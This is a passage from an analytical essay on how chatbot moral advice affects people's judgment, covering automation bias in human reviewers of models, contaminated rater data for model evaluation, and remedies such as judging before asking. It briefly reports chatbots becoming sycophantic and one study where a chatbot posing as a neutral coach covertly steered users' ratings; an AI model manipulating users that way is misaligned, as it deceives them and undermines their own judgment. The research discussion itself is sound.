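Chatbots increasingly remember past conversations and adapt to their users. This could weaken premise 5, since two people who ask the same question would be less likely to get the same answer. It could also make chatbots more sycophantic. If Jason complains to a chatbot about his sister-in-law for months, it will have a long record of the family's quarrels that contains only his account.

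*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant trial. The Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people talk to a chatbot every day for five days about relationship topics such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship. One version of the chatbot had access to earlier sessions, another had a profile of the user drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

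How useful participants found the chatbot and how close they felt to it changed over the week, mostly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. Personalization made some difference to how receptive they were to advice and how much they disclosed. Giving the chatbot information about the user also had a small effect in the earlier experiment on personal advice.

Neither study tested whether personalized chatbots give people in the same situation different moral verdicts, or whether they side with the user more often. Researchers could test this by asking a chatbot the same moral question twice, each time with a different user's history. Without such a test, personalization can't be used as evidence for or against the argument.

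### Whether moral opinion is narrowing

A shift in average opinion is not the same as a loss of variety. One simple measure of variety is the chance that two people picked at random disagree. If a share $q$ of a population endorses an act, that chance is

$$2q(1-q)$$

Variety of opinion is greatest when people are evenly split. Advice that moves support for an act from 20% to 50% therefore increases variety, even though it may have changed many people's minds.

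In the American trolley experiment, ChatGPT's inconsistent advice left people more divided than they would have been if everyone had received the same advice, whichever it was. Among those it advised against pushing, 25% endorsed pushing, so two people picked at random from that group would disagree about 38% of the time. Among those it advised to push, 63% endorsed it, and two people would disagree about 47% of the time. If we combine the two groups equally, 44% endorse pushing and two people would disagree about 49% of the time.

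There is very little direct evidence on whether ordinary chatbot use is narrowing the range of people's moral opinions. The slanted writing assistants and the two chatbots with opposite principles moved average views in directions researchers had chosen. The Metaculus study covered a real crowd of forecasters, but not moral questions.

The donation experiment comes closer, because it used an ordinary chatbot and a decision with a moral side. The margins of error around the average donations were about the same size with ChatGPT's advice, human advice and no advice, but this may not mean that donations were equally varied in all three groups. Maier and colleagues appear to have calculated the margins from a single estimate of the spread for everyone, so the margins would be similar even if ChatGPT had narrowed the range of donations.

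A proper test would give some people regular access to a chatbot and others none for several months. Researchers would measure how often people within each group disagreed about a wide range of moral questions, before and after. They would have to find people willing to go without chatbots, and even those people would still be influenced by chatbots indirectly, through friends, articles and sermons. If moral opinion narrowed in both groups at once, comparing the groups would not reveal it.

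## Human judgment as a check on a model's moral errors

A person who reviews a model's recommendations can lose the independence that makes the review useful, even if moral opinion in their society stays as varied as ever. Much depends on these reviewers because laws on automated decisions generally rely on human oversight as the safeguard, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

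### A reviewer who gives way

Suppose a hospital has a model advise whether staff may override a patient's refusal of treatment, and a reviewer checks each recommendation. The model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. Judging alone, the reviewer would be wrong in 20% of cases, whether or not the model is wrong. Because the answer is always yes or no, she disagrees with the model whenever exactly one of them is wrong. She objects to 8 of its 10 errors and misses the other 2. She also wrongly objects to 18 of its 90 correct recommendations.

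Now suppose she reads each recommendation and gives way in half of all disagreements, no matter who is right:

| | Judging alone | Giving way in half of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors she catches | 8 | 4 |
| Model errors that pass | 2 | 6 |
| Mistaken objections | 18 | 9 |
| Her own accuracy | 80% | 85% |

Her accuracy rises because she drops nine mistaken objections and only four good ones. Write $m$ for the model's error rate, $e$ for hers when she judges alone, and $y$ for the share of disagreements in which she gives way. Dropping mistaken objections gains her $y\,e(1-m)$, and dropping good ones costs her $y\,m(1-e)$, so

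$$\text{change in her accuracy} = y\,(e-m)$$

$$\text{share of the model's errors she catches} = (1-e)(1-y)$$

Deferring to the model raises her accuracy whenever the model errs less often than she does, but it always lowers the share of the model's errors that she catches. A study that compared only her accuracy with and without the model would show a five-point improvement.

Giving way to the model half the time cuts the reviewer's errors from 20 to 15, but it makes her less useful as a check on the model. If her verdict is final and only the total number of errors matters, the hospital should drop her and follow the model, which makes 10. She is worth having if her objections prompt further review, for example by a colleague. Suppose the colleague is always right. When the reviewer judges alone, she sends the colleague 26 of every 100 cases, and 2 errors remain. When she gives way half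 the time, she sends 13, and 6 errors remain. The hospital might still welcome the change, because she makes fewer errors and her colleague has half as many cases to review.

How selectively she gives way also matters. Berger and colleagues found that people gave way in 34% of disagreements when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. At those rates, she would catch 6.4 of the AI's 10 errors. Her accuracy would be 84.5%, almost the same as in the table, but she would be a much better check on the AI.

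### Verdicts recorded before and after the advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The most useful studies of this bias record what people thought before they saw the output.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness testimony about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the third case, a supposed AI gave an assessment opposite to what the testimony supported. Of the 74 people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 49 were right (66%). After seeing it, only 32 were (43%).

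Only 10 of the 74 ended up with the AI's verdict, so the other 32 must have settled on "medium." These 32 no longer clearly objected to the AI's error, though they had not adopted it. Counting only people who fully adopted the AI's verdict would have missed most of the loss. The AI did help when it was right. In the other two cases, 63% of people who saw its assessments first judged both correctly, compared with 35% of people who judged first.

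In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts' performance improved overall with the AI, but its wrong estimates overturned their initially correct assessments at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. Some of the pathologists' reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, which the study couldn't measure because the experts never repeated the task without the AI. Time pressure didn't make reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

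A military experiment seems at first to show much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point with 702 young members of the public from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change their answers. The researchers report that members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%, while both groups rejected correct advice in about 45%.

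These percentages appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right or matched the participant's first answer. The design should have produced about 1,560 such trials from the public, close to the published count of 1,592. The paper's regression covers only trials with wrong advice and predicts rates of 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets. The 45% probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is poor evidence that people stubbornly reject good advice. Training may explain the cadets' lower rate, as the researchers suggest, but the two groups also took the test three years apart.

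### Wrong advice in medicine

Training did not fully protect doctors from AI errors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

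The other group read correct recommendations, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. A study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did make that comparison. Correct AI support helped them greatly, and incorrect support made them less accurate than they had been unaided.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest losses, a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

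Reviewers may do even worse with systems that rarely err. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. If the same is true of moral advice, reviewers would catch a smaller share of a better model's errors, although the model would make fewer of them.

### Reviewers at work

Evidence from real workplaces is less worrying. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk-assessment tools, finds no sign of over-reliance. In the first randomized field trial (sample of 1,891), judges followed a tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without the tool. Several studies found that judges often overrode such tools, and one found that a tool's influence declined over time. These tools give judges a score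 or a recommendation, but not the fluent explanation a chatbot would add.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also reports reassuring results, from a randomized trial in real clinics. A statistical classifier could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence that physicians avoided copying rare errors, because they could adopt a few of the chatbot's mistakes without making their notes look different overall.

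Officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The hospital reviewer would have to give way in nearly nine of ten disagreements to reach a rate that low.

But the officials may agree with RisCanvi because they would have given the same ratings themselves. Their records can't show whether this is the reason, because the officials see the tool's rating before they confirm or change it. According to Agudo and colleagues, this is the usual sequence in the public sector, where governments also use automated systems for decisions about social assistance. A welfare office that works this way has no record of what its staff would have decided alone, so it can't calculate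 how many errors they stopped catching.

Public confidence wouldn't reveal the problem either. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. Giving a human the final say removed that difference overall, even when the human barely scrutinized the algorithm's recommendation.

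Most of these tasks have factual answers, although the consequences are morally serious. A hospital reviewer who gave way 37% of the time, the rate for the bridge dilemma in the Kobe experiment, would catch five of the model's ten errors. But that dilemma has no agreed answer, so mistakes on it can't be counted.

### How the reviewer's own judgment can drift

In the discussion so far, the reviewer's first verdict stays the same however long she works with the model. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found that first answers can change too. In the study, 50 people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of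 the time.

New participants gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, participants changed theirs 33% of the time, compared with 11% when they saw other people's answers instead. Participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces, also shifted. These were "more sad" about 50% of the time at the start and 61% by the last block of trials. People paired with other people's answers showed no such drift.

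The network exaggerated the bias because its training answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point tilt toward "sad," it reproduced the 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. If a system can't tell cases apart, it matches the most training answers by always giving the more common one. People's moral verdicts are noisy too, so a slight bias that people share could become a strong one in a model trained on their verdicts. The effect won't be the same size in chatbots, which learn from much more than two possible answers.

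The AI label also mattered more here than in most of the experiments on moral advice. People changed their answers in 17% of disagreements when they thought the network's answers came from a person, and in 32% when they thought other people's answers came from an AI. Perhaps people expect a machine to be good at averaging faces but not especially good at ethics.

Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but this experiment covered only one cycle of it. Nobody trained a second network on the answers of people who had worked with the first, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing or leveled off.

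If the hospital reviewer drifted in this way, her errors would no longer be independent of the model's. Suppose her chance of sharing each of its errors rose from 20% to 40%. She would object to 6 of the 10 errors, give way on half of those, and catch 3.

### Trusting an advisor who agrees

A reviewer could protect herself by learning how reliable the model is, but she rarely finds out whether a moral verdict was right. She does know how often the model agrees with her. If she is right with probability $a$, the model with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

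$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an advisor who is 80% accurate in 62% of cases, and with one who is 60% accurate in 54% of cases. Agreement is therefore a reasonable clue to an advisor's reliability, as long as the two don't tend to make the same mistakes.

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) tested how people come to trust advisors with and without feedback on their own answers. The 46 participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, then heard from one of four simulated advisors. The advisors were right either 80% or 60% of the time and, separately, agreed with the participant either 80% or 60% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The other half, who heard no tone, reported more trust in advisors who agreed with them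 more often, and the advisors' accuracy made no detectable difference to these ratings. Accuracy had some effect on how far the advice moved their answers, but agreement had a larger effect.

One of the advisors was right only 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time. It agreed slightly more often when they were wrong than when they were right, so its agreement should have made them a little less confident. A reviewer could similarly come to trust a model that shares her blind spots because it agrees with her.

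People don't always prefer agreement. Park and colleagues' participants most often wanted advice from the chatbot that argued from their values for the opposite decision. That preference weakened when Park and colleagues asked which advisor they would use for new tasks, including ones where it would act on their behalf. Participants then moved toward the advisor that shared their values and recommended the decision those values favored. More participants refused to let any advisor act for them (38%) than refused to consult one (12%).

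### When raters have consulted a model

People also check models before anyone uses them. Companies train chatbots partly on human feedback. Raters judge replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Researchers also test models by measuring how often the models' moral verdicts match people's. Both methods work less well if those people got their verdicts from a model.

Suppose the hospital reviewer is a rater whose verdicts are used to score the model. Judging alone, she agrees with the model in 74 of 100 cases. If she consults it and adopts its verdict in half of the cases where they disagree, she agrees in 87. The model's score rises by 13 points even though the model hasn't changed. Her verdicts become more accurate, going from 80% to 85%, but they correct fewer of the model's errors.

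A contaminated key can also produce the wrong ranking of models. Suppose a rival is better than the first model: it is right 92% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those of the rater and the first model. The rival scores 75% with the independent key and narrowly beats the first model. With the contaminated key it scores 79% but loses by eight points.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 raters did subjective labeling tasks. Raters who saw a model's suggested labels didn't work any faster, but they felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly toward the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade models, scores on some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters in this experiment saw the suggestions openly, but in ordinary rating work a rater may ask a chatbot without anyone knowing.

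*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) cites evidence that many paid online workers use language models for tasks such as summarizing. Raters may be less tempted to use a model for moral judgments, since clicking "wrong" or "permissible" takes less effort than writing a summary. But their cheating would also be harder to detect, because software that looks for AI-written text can't analyze a multiple-choice answer. The paper proposes scoring workers on how much information their answers add to what language models' answers already provide. An honest rater who happens to think like the models might look much like one who copied them.

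*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about emotional distress, told raters not to use AI, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied a post's text. It acknowledges that no set of precautions can rule out AI use completely. These precautions also address only AI use during the task. A rater who discussed assisted dying with a chatbot a month earlier and came around to its view would pass every check without breaking any rules.

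Human verdicts from before chatbots became common avoid some of these problems. Reddit users who voted on quarrels then were not influenced by the models that researchers now test against their votes. But the old threads may be in the models' training data, and old verdicts can't cover new questions.

Researchers also use models to help choose the questions. Park and colleagues started with 200 dilemmas and had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, identify the values in conflict in each. They kept the 18 on which the models agreed and that met several other conditions. This suited their study, which needed clear conflicts, and human annotators checked the replies written for it. But choosing cases this way would weaken a test designed to find models' moral errors, because it would leave out those that the models interpret differently.

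### The case for the assisted reviewer

Unaided human judgment may not be worth protecting if it is bad enough. *Man and machine* collects experiments in which anchoring, hindsight, the framing of a question and bias against other groups swayed judges. Asylum decisions vary greatly between judges even when cases are assigned at random. In a study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of offending or failing to appear almost as often as those with a 48% risk. People can also introduce bias when they override a tool. When judges in Virginia departed from a sentencing tool's advice, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

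A model can be less flawed than the people it learns from. In the bail study, a model trained only to predict the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, presumably because it left out much of their inconsistency. Likewise, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every language model tested gave sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers treat that average as a minimal standard of accuracy, but a model can meet it while repeating every bias the judges share.

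A stronger reply is that models may already make the same mistakes as people, as Spiro's forecasting results suggest. Suppose that the hospital reviewer, judging alone, makes 6 of the model's 10 errors and 14 others. She can then catch only 4 of the model's errors. If she defers to the model in half of their disagreements, she catches 2, so deferring makes her miss two more errors, rather than four as before. Her accuracy still rises from 80% to 85%, as it did before, so we can't tell from her accuracy how much independence she had to lose. She was never much of a check on the model in this case, so keeping its advice from her would do little good.

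Advice could also improve the reviewer's own judgment. Glickman and Sharot had people estimate what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of people's first estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. They gave these estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they were not copying it. A biased algorithm worsened estimates by just as much, yet participants believed that the accurate one had influenced them more.

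Better judgment helps the hospital reviewer only if she also gives way more selectively. If she never made a mistake on her own but still gave way in half of all disagreements, she would catch only 5 of the 10 errors. Some evidence suggests that people can be selective for good reasons. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when researchers described the advisor as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The matched public sample changed their answers at almost the same rate under both descriptions.

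### What would have to be measured

To find out whether advice weakens the check, researchers need to know the reviewer's verdict before the advice, the model's recommendation, the reviewer's final verdict, and the correct answer by a standard that comes from neither of them, for each case. They could then report how often reviewers disagreed with the model's wrong recommendations before and after the advice, separately from overall accuracy. The first verdicts would also show how many of the model's errors reviewers already shared.

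Testing whether reviewers catch a model's moral errors requires a standard of correctness, which is hard to get for moral questions. Researchers could use cases where the major moral theories agree, or plant a specific flaw in the model's recommendation, such as overlooking a promise that clearly matters. They could also have a panel deliberate at length without AI, although its members may already have absorbed chatbots' views. Planted flaws would have to be rare, because reviewers who see an error in every third case will probably be more alert than reviewers in ordinary work.

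Measuring drift would take months. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without a model, then give both groups new cases with no advice. If the group that had worked with the model now shared more of its known errors, that group would have become a worse check even on cases where it never saw a recommendation. If the group had mainly learned what the model gets right, the advice would have made its members better reviewers. Researchers need to test raters the same way and also record which models they use outside work.

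## Ways of asking for advice that protect a person's own judgment

A hospital reviewer can record her verdict before she sees the model's, and people who ask chatbots about their own lives can do the same. This is one of several proposals for taking a chatbot's advice without losing one's own judgment. Some keep people from all making the same errors. Others help a person understand her verdict, but she may still reach the same mistaken verdict as other people.

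### Judging before asking

Suppose Jason writes "I did nothing wrong" on a piece of paper and then asks a chatbot about the T-shirt. The chatbot's reply did not influence his written verdict, so that verdict is useful to other people even if he later abandons it. In the copying model, counting people's first verdicts instead of their final ones would raise the reliability of a majority vote among 101 people from 81% back to 98%.

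People's final verdicts were better than their first, though, at 66% compared with 60%. Based on these numbers, Jason should act on his second verdict, but an ethics committee or an online forum should count his first.

Writing down a verdict before asking a chatbot for advice protects it only from the reply that follows. If someone has spent a year asking chatbots about family quarrels, his first verdict already reflects what they told him.

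It is less clear whether writing down a verdict makes people more reluctant to change it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes software that hides a language model's output until an accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or make accountants more likely to keep a wrong first answer. Many people in Kobe and in the Spanish study of witness testimony gave up verdicts they had already stated, but the advice might have influenced them even more if they had not stated one first.

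How sure people are of their first verdict probably matters more than whether they write it down. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 206 cases in which a person's recorded answer differed from an AI's. People took the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% when it was highest. The analysis was exploratory, with only 27 participants and no moral questions, but it fits the Kobe result for the switch dilemma, where unsure people reversed their verdicts more often. If so, Jason is unlikely to stick to a verdict he wrote down in two seconds.

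The order in which people consult sources matters too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people judge products such as a camera and a dog leash after reading customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews, in either order. The summary had more influence when people read it first, while the reviews had about as much influence in either position. This may well not apply to moral advice, because choosing a product like these doesn't involve a person's conscience. If it does apply, Jason should talk to his brother before he asks the chatbot.

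Writing down a verdict before asking an AI for advice also gives a person a record of what she thought without the advice, which a general warning about AI influence does not. She still has to decide whether the reply gave her a good reason to change her mind.

Organizations can go further and never show the reviewer the advice at all. Berger and colleagues studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. Take the hospital reviewer who is right 80% of the time, the model that is right 90% of the time, and a colleague as good as the reviewer. The reviewer and the model are both right in 72% of cases and disagree in 26%, so if everyone's errors are independent, the final verdict is right with probability

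$$0.72 + 0.26 \times 0.8 \approx 0.93$$

That is more accurate than the reviewer who saw the advice and gave way half the time (85%), and more accurate than the model alone (90%). The hospital needs a second person's time in about a quarter of cases. The gain shrinks if the two colleagues make the same errors, which is very likely on moral questions. Berger and colleagues found that tiebreakers sided with the AI when it was correct more often than people who had read its correct advice adopted it, so withholding the AI's advice need not waste its correct answers.

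### Opposing advice: the cadet study

Another remedy is to hear the case against the advice. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested something close to this with 62 US military cadets (average age 19). For three months, as part of a military strategy course, the cadets worked with an advisor in a simulated command center. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot and 21 to a human, and both kinds of advisor helped with the same tasks, such as checking targets.

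At the end, each cadet read about an imaginary war and chose who should die:

| Option | Soldiers who die | Civilians who die | Deaths in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | None | 6 million |
| 2 | Most | A minority | 6 million |
| 3 | Some | Some | 5 million |
| 4 | A minority | Most | 5 million |
| 5 | None | All | 4 million |

The cadets first chose without advice, and the median choice was option 2. They then read their advisor's recommendation to minimize total deaths, which favors option 5, and chose again. Finally, the same advisor recommended minimizing civilian deaths, which favors option 1, and they chose a third time.

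The first recommendation changed the answers of 30 cadets, or 48%. The robot and the human were equally persuasive. After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again, and 16 returned to their original answers. Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 as having integrated the new advice into a lasting change of stance.

The paper's other figures suggest a different description. In all, 34 cadets changed their answers after the second recommendation, so six of them had stood firm against the first. Every one of these 34 moved toward saving civilians. Compared with their first answers, 19 cadets finished more protective of civilians and only one finished less so. Together, these counts fix where everyone ended up:

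| Response to the first recommendation | Back at first answer | More protective of civilians | Less protective of civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer (30) | 16 | 13 | 1 |
| Did not change (32) | 26 | 6 | 0 |

In 13 of the 14 "lasting" changes, the cadet moved past their starting point toward the second recommendation, and the first recommendation had almost no remaining effect.

### Restored judgment or the latest message

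Tossell and colleagues call the return a "moral rebound," in which people reassert their own norms after going along with advice. Some of the explanations support this. One cadet wrote of the final choice, "This was my original answer." Very few said they were simply following the advisor, and fewer mentioned trusting it the second time.

But 13 cadets went past their original view, which they had no reason to do if they were only recovering it. The six who had resisted the first recommendation gave way to the second, which is hard to describe as recovery. Even the 16 who returned to their original view are ambiguous, because someone who started at option 1 could go no further than option 1 and would have ended there whether he was reasserting himself or obeying the last thing he read.

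The reasons cadets gave also followed the advice. After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot advisor wrote about minimizing deaths. After the second, nine did, and the number who wrote about protecting civilians rose from 14 to 24. The cadets may have thought harder and found better reasons, or they may have justified whatever they had just chosen.

All of the cadets heard the recommendations in the same order, and the second one agreed with the way most of them already leaned, so both explanations predict roughly the same result. Reversing the order for half of the cadets would separate the two explanations. The two groups should finish in about the same place if people recover their own judgment after hearing both sides, and in different places if they follow the latest message. A group that answered three times with no advice would show how much people move just from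 being asked again. The overshoot suggests that sensitivity to the latest message was the larger factor, but it doesn't rule out that some cadets came back to a view they actually held.

When a group of people get opposing advice and all hear the same side last, the last message pushes them all in the same direction, so the opposing advice has only changed which errors they share. Randomizing the order for each person would fix this, because the pushes would go in both directions and largely cancel out in a vote. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting the competing values together instead, but they didn't test this.

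### A model that argues the other side

A user could also ask a chatbot to disagree with them every time. The Kobe experiment in effect tested this, since ChatGPT argued against whatever each person had said. It shows that the method shifts people's views, but not whether their new views are better.

We can work out when they would. Let $p$ be the chance that a person's first verdict is right, $s_w$ the chance that she switches when it is wrong, and $s_r$ the chance that she switches when it is right. The counterargument changes her reliability by

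$$(1-p)\,s_w - p\,s_r$$

If people who are right 60% of the time switched in 37% of cases, whether or not they were right, their reliability would fall to about 53%, and a majority of 101 would be right only about 70% of the time, down from 98%. This is worse than the shared advisor's result in the copying model, even though nobody's errors have become correlated. The method helps only if people switch more often when they are wrong than when they are right. At the rates Berger and colleagues found ($s_w = 0.34$ when wrong and $s_r = 0.20$ when right), reliability would rise slightly, from 60% to about 62%. For people who start at 70%, the same rates would lower it to 66%, because they have more right answers to lose.

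Asking an AI to play devil's advocate is best for people who have good reason to doubt their first verdict, such as a father who knows he favors one of his sons. It may also protect their personal independence, because they have to face an argument they might have avoided, but they gain no independence if they change their minds whenever the AI objects.

### Chatbots that decline

Krügel and colleagues point out that developers can train chatbots to refuse moral advice. A refusal preserves all three kinds of independence, provided the person then thinks the question through instead of asking another chatbot. But it also leaves her without help, and some people who ask have nobody better to turn to. Andreas Ostermaier, one of Krügel's co-authors, says in Jørgensen's *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?* (2023) that regulation could require chatbots not to answer certain questions, but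 that a perfectly safe chatbot might be boring and useless.

Selective refusal may lead some people to accept more of the advice an AI does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI. The AI advised some participants on every decision and others on only some decisions. The researchers chose at random which decisions to skip, so the advice was equally good in both groups. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes withheld it, while the others tended to accept less. The researchers think that self-rated experts find it tiring to keep weighing recommendations against their own views, and that getting no advice on some decisions gives them a break.

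If this carries over to ethics, a chatbot that declines to discuss abortion might have more influence when it later advises the same user about her sister. The effect would be strongest on people who think they are good judges of right and wrong. That seems to include most people, since 79% of participants in the first trolley experiment rated themselves more ethical than the others. But financial decisions are very different from moral ones, and one finance experiment is not enough reason to refuse to build cautious chatbots.

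### Balanced answers

A chatbot can instead list considerations on both sides and let the user decide, which guards against deference because the chatbot gives no verdict. Some evidence shows that people like such answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) tested replies from five leading models to contested political questions, including one-sided replies and replies with a short paragraph for each side. People who strongly disagreed about an issue often agreed about which replies were good. But the study measured approval, and a reply that both sides approve of could still change their views.

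Direct tests of whether balanced answers shift moral verdicts are hard to find, and the closest evidence is discouraging. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies to people who had behaved badly, and readers often took the replies as approval. The cadets also received both sides, one after the other, and many finished with a different view from the one they started with.

A balanced answer can mislead by leaving something out. In the care home example, a chatbot could weigh the father's safety and the family's exhaustion against his wish to stay in his own house, but omit the promise. The answer would look fair, and its readers may all overlook the promise too.

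A balanced answer can also mislead, because giving each side one paragraph suggests that the sides are about equally strong. That is wrong for a question like whether an employer may keep a worker's wages. Wang and colleagues cite a related finding by Govers and colleagues that AI summaries of polarized online discussions led readers to see the discussions as balanced.

### Socratic chatbots

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers make a more ambitious proposal in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020). Their assistant would ask a user Socratic questions and leave the conclusion to her. It would ask what she means by "disrespectful," point out where her reasons conflict and supply relevant facts. Lara and Deckers reject systems that decide moral questions for people, and they are also wary of systems that compute what a user should do from her stated values.

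This remedy is the one most directly aimed at personal independence. A woman who has answered ten good questions about her father's care should be able to explain her verdict and apply it to a new case, which is what Hills means by understanding. Answering such questions takes time and effort, and people who consult a chatbot to escape a hard choice may not want to give either.

Questions can also steer people. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues used posed as a neutral ethics coach and mostly asked questions, yet people's ratings moved in the direction it had secret instructions to push them. A question such as "Have you thought about how hard the manager's relative has looked for work?" is also an argument for leniency. An honest Socratic assistant, the kind Lara and Deckers had in mind, might move people less, or in no particular direction, but a user can't tell from the form of the conversation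 which kind she is talking to. And if a popular assistant never asks about promises, its users will share that gap in their reasoning.

People's errors should be more varied if they work out their own considerations before asking for advice. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that in creative work, ideas stayed almost as varied as before when people supplied them and AI only refined the wording, though writing styles converged. Someone could likewise write out her reasons about her father and then ask a chatbot to test them. But the study also found that the way of working that reduced variety was attractive to individuals on average. In the copying model, too, each person gains six points of reliability from the advisor while the group loses 17. People therefore have little reason of their own to choose the slower method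 of thinking first.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated October 29, 2026, organizes its guidelines for model behavior around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

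*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about users who may regret what they ask for, which is the passage closest to moral advice. If someone wants to send an angry email, the model can raise overlooked considerations and "help the user reflect," but it should not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This is fairly close to the Socratic idea. Mowshowitz complains that many of the guidelines' new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases.

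Anthropic's public constitution for Claude describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model. According to an analysis in Lawfare, it prescribes professional reticence on contested political and social questions. Anthropic also hopes Claude will be skilled at handling particular ethical situations, more than at ethical theory, in a way that people from many traditions would recognize as sensible, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. The Lawfare analysis objects that the document's core values, such as personal autonomy and individual wellbeing, are those of rich Western democracies. If that is right, Claude could withhold its opinion on abortion and still bring those values to its advice on every family quarrel.

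Most moral advice concerns quarrels like these. A model that withheld its opinion on contested public questions would not tell a million people what to think about euthanasia, but it could still give Jason a verdict on his question about a T-shirt, because that is a private matter. OpenAI's passage on reflection covers his case better, but a model following it still selects which considerations to raise, and it may raise the same ones for everybody.

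Developers test whether their models follow these guidelines. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests. Such tests grade the model's behavior, so to learn whether a reply leaves people's judgment intact, a developer would also have to ask readers for their verdicts before and after they read it.

### Labels and training

Telling people that advice comes from an AI is easy, and regulators favor it, but in most of the experiments it barely reduced the influence of the advice. Ostermaier notes that his team even told participants that the chatbot imitates human language. He and his co-authors had more hope for training in digital and ethical literacy, which would teach people how chatbots work and how to reason about moral questions. They recommended this training but did not test it.

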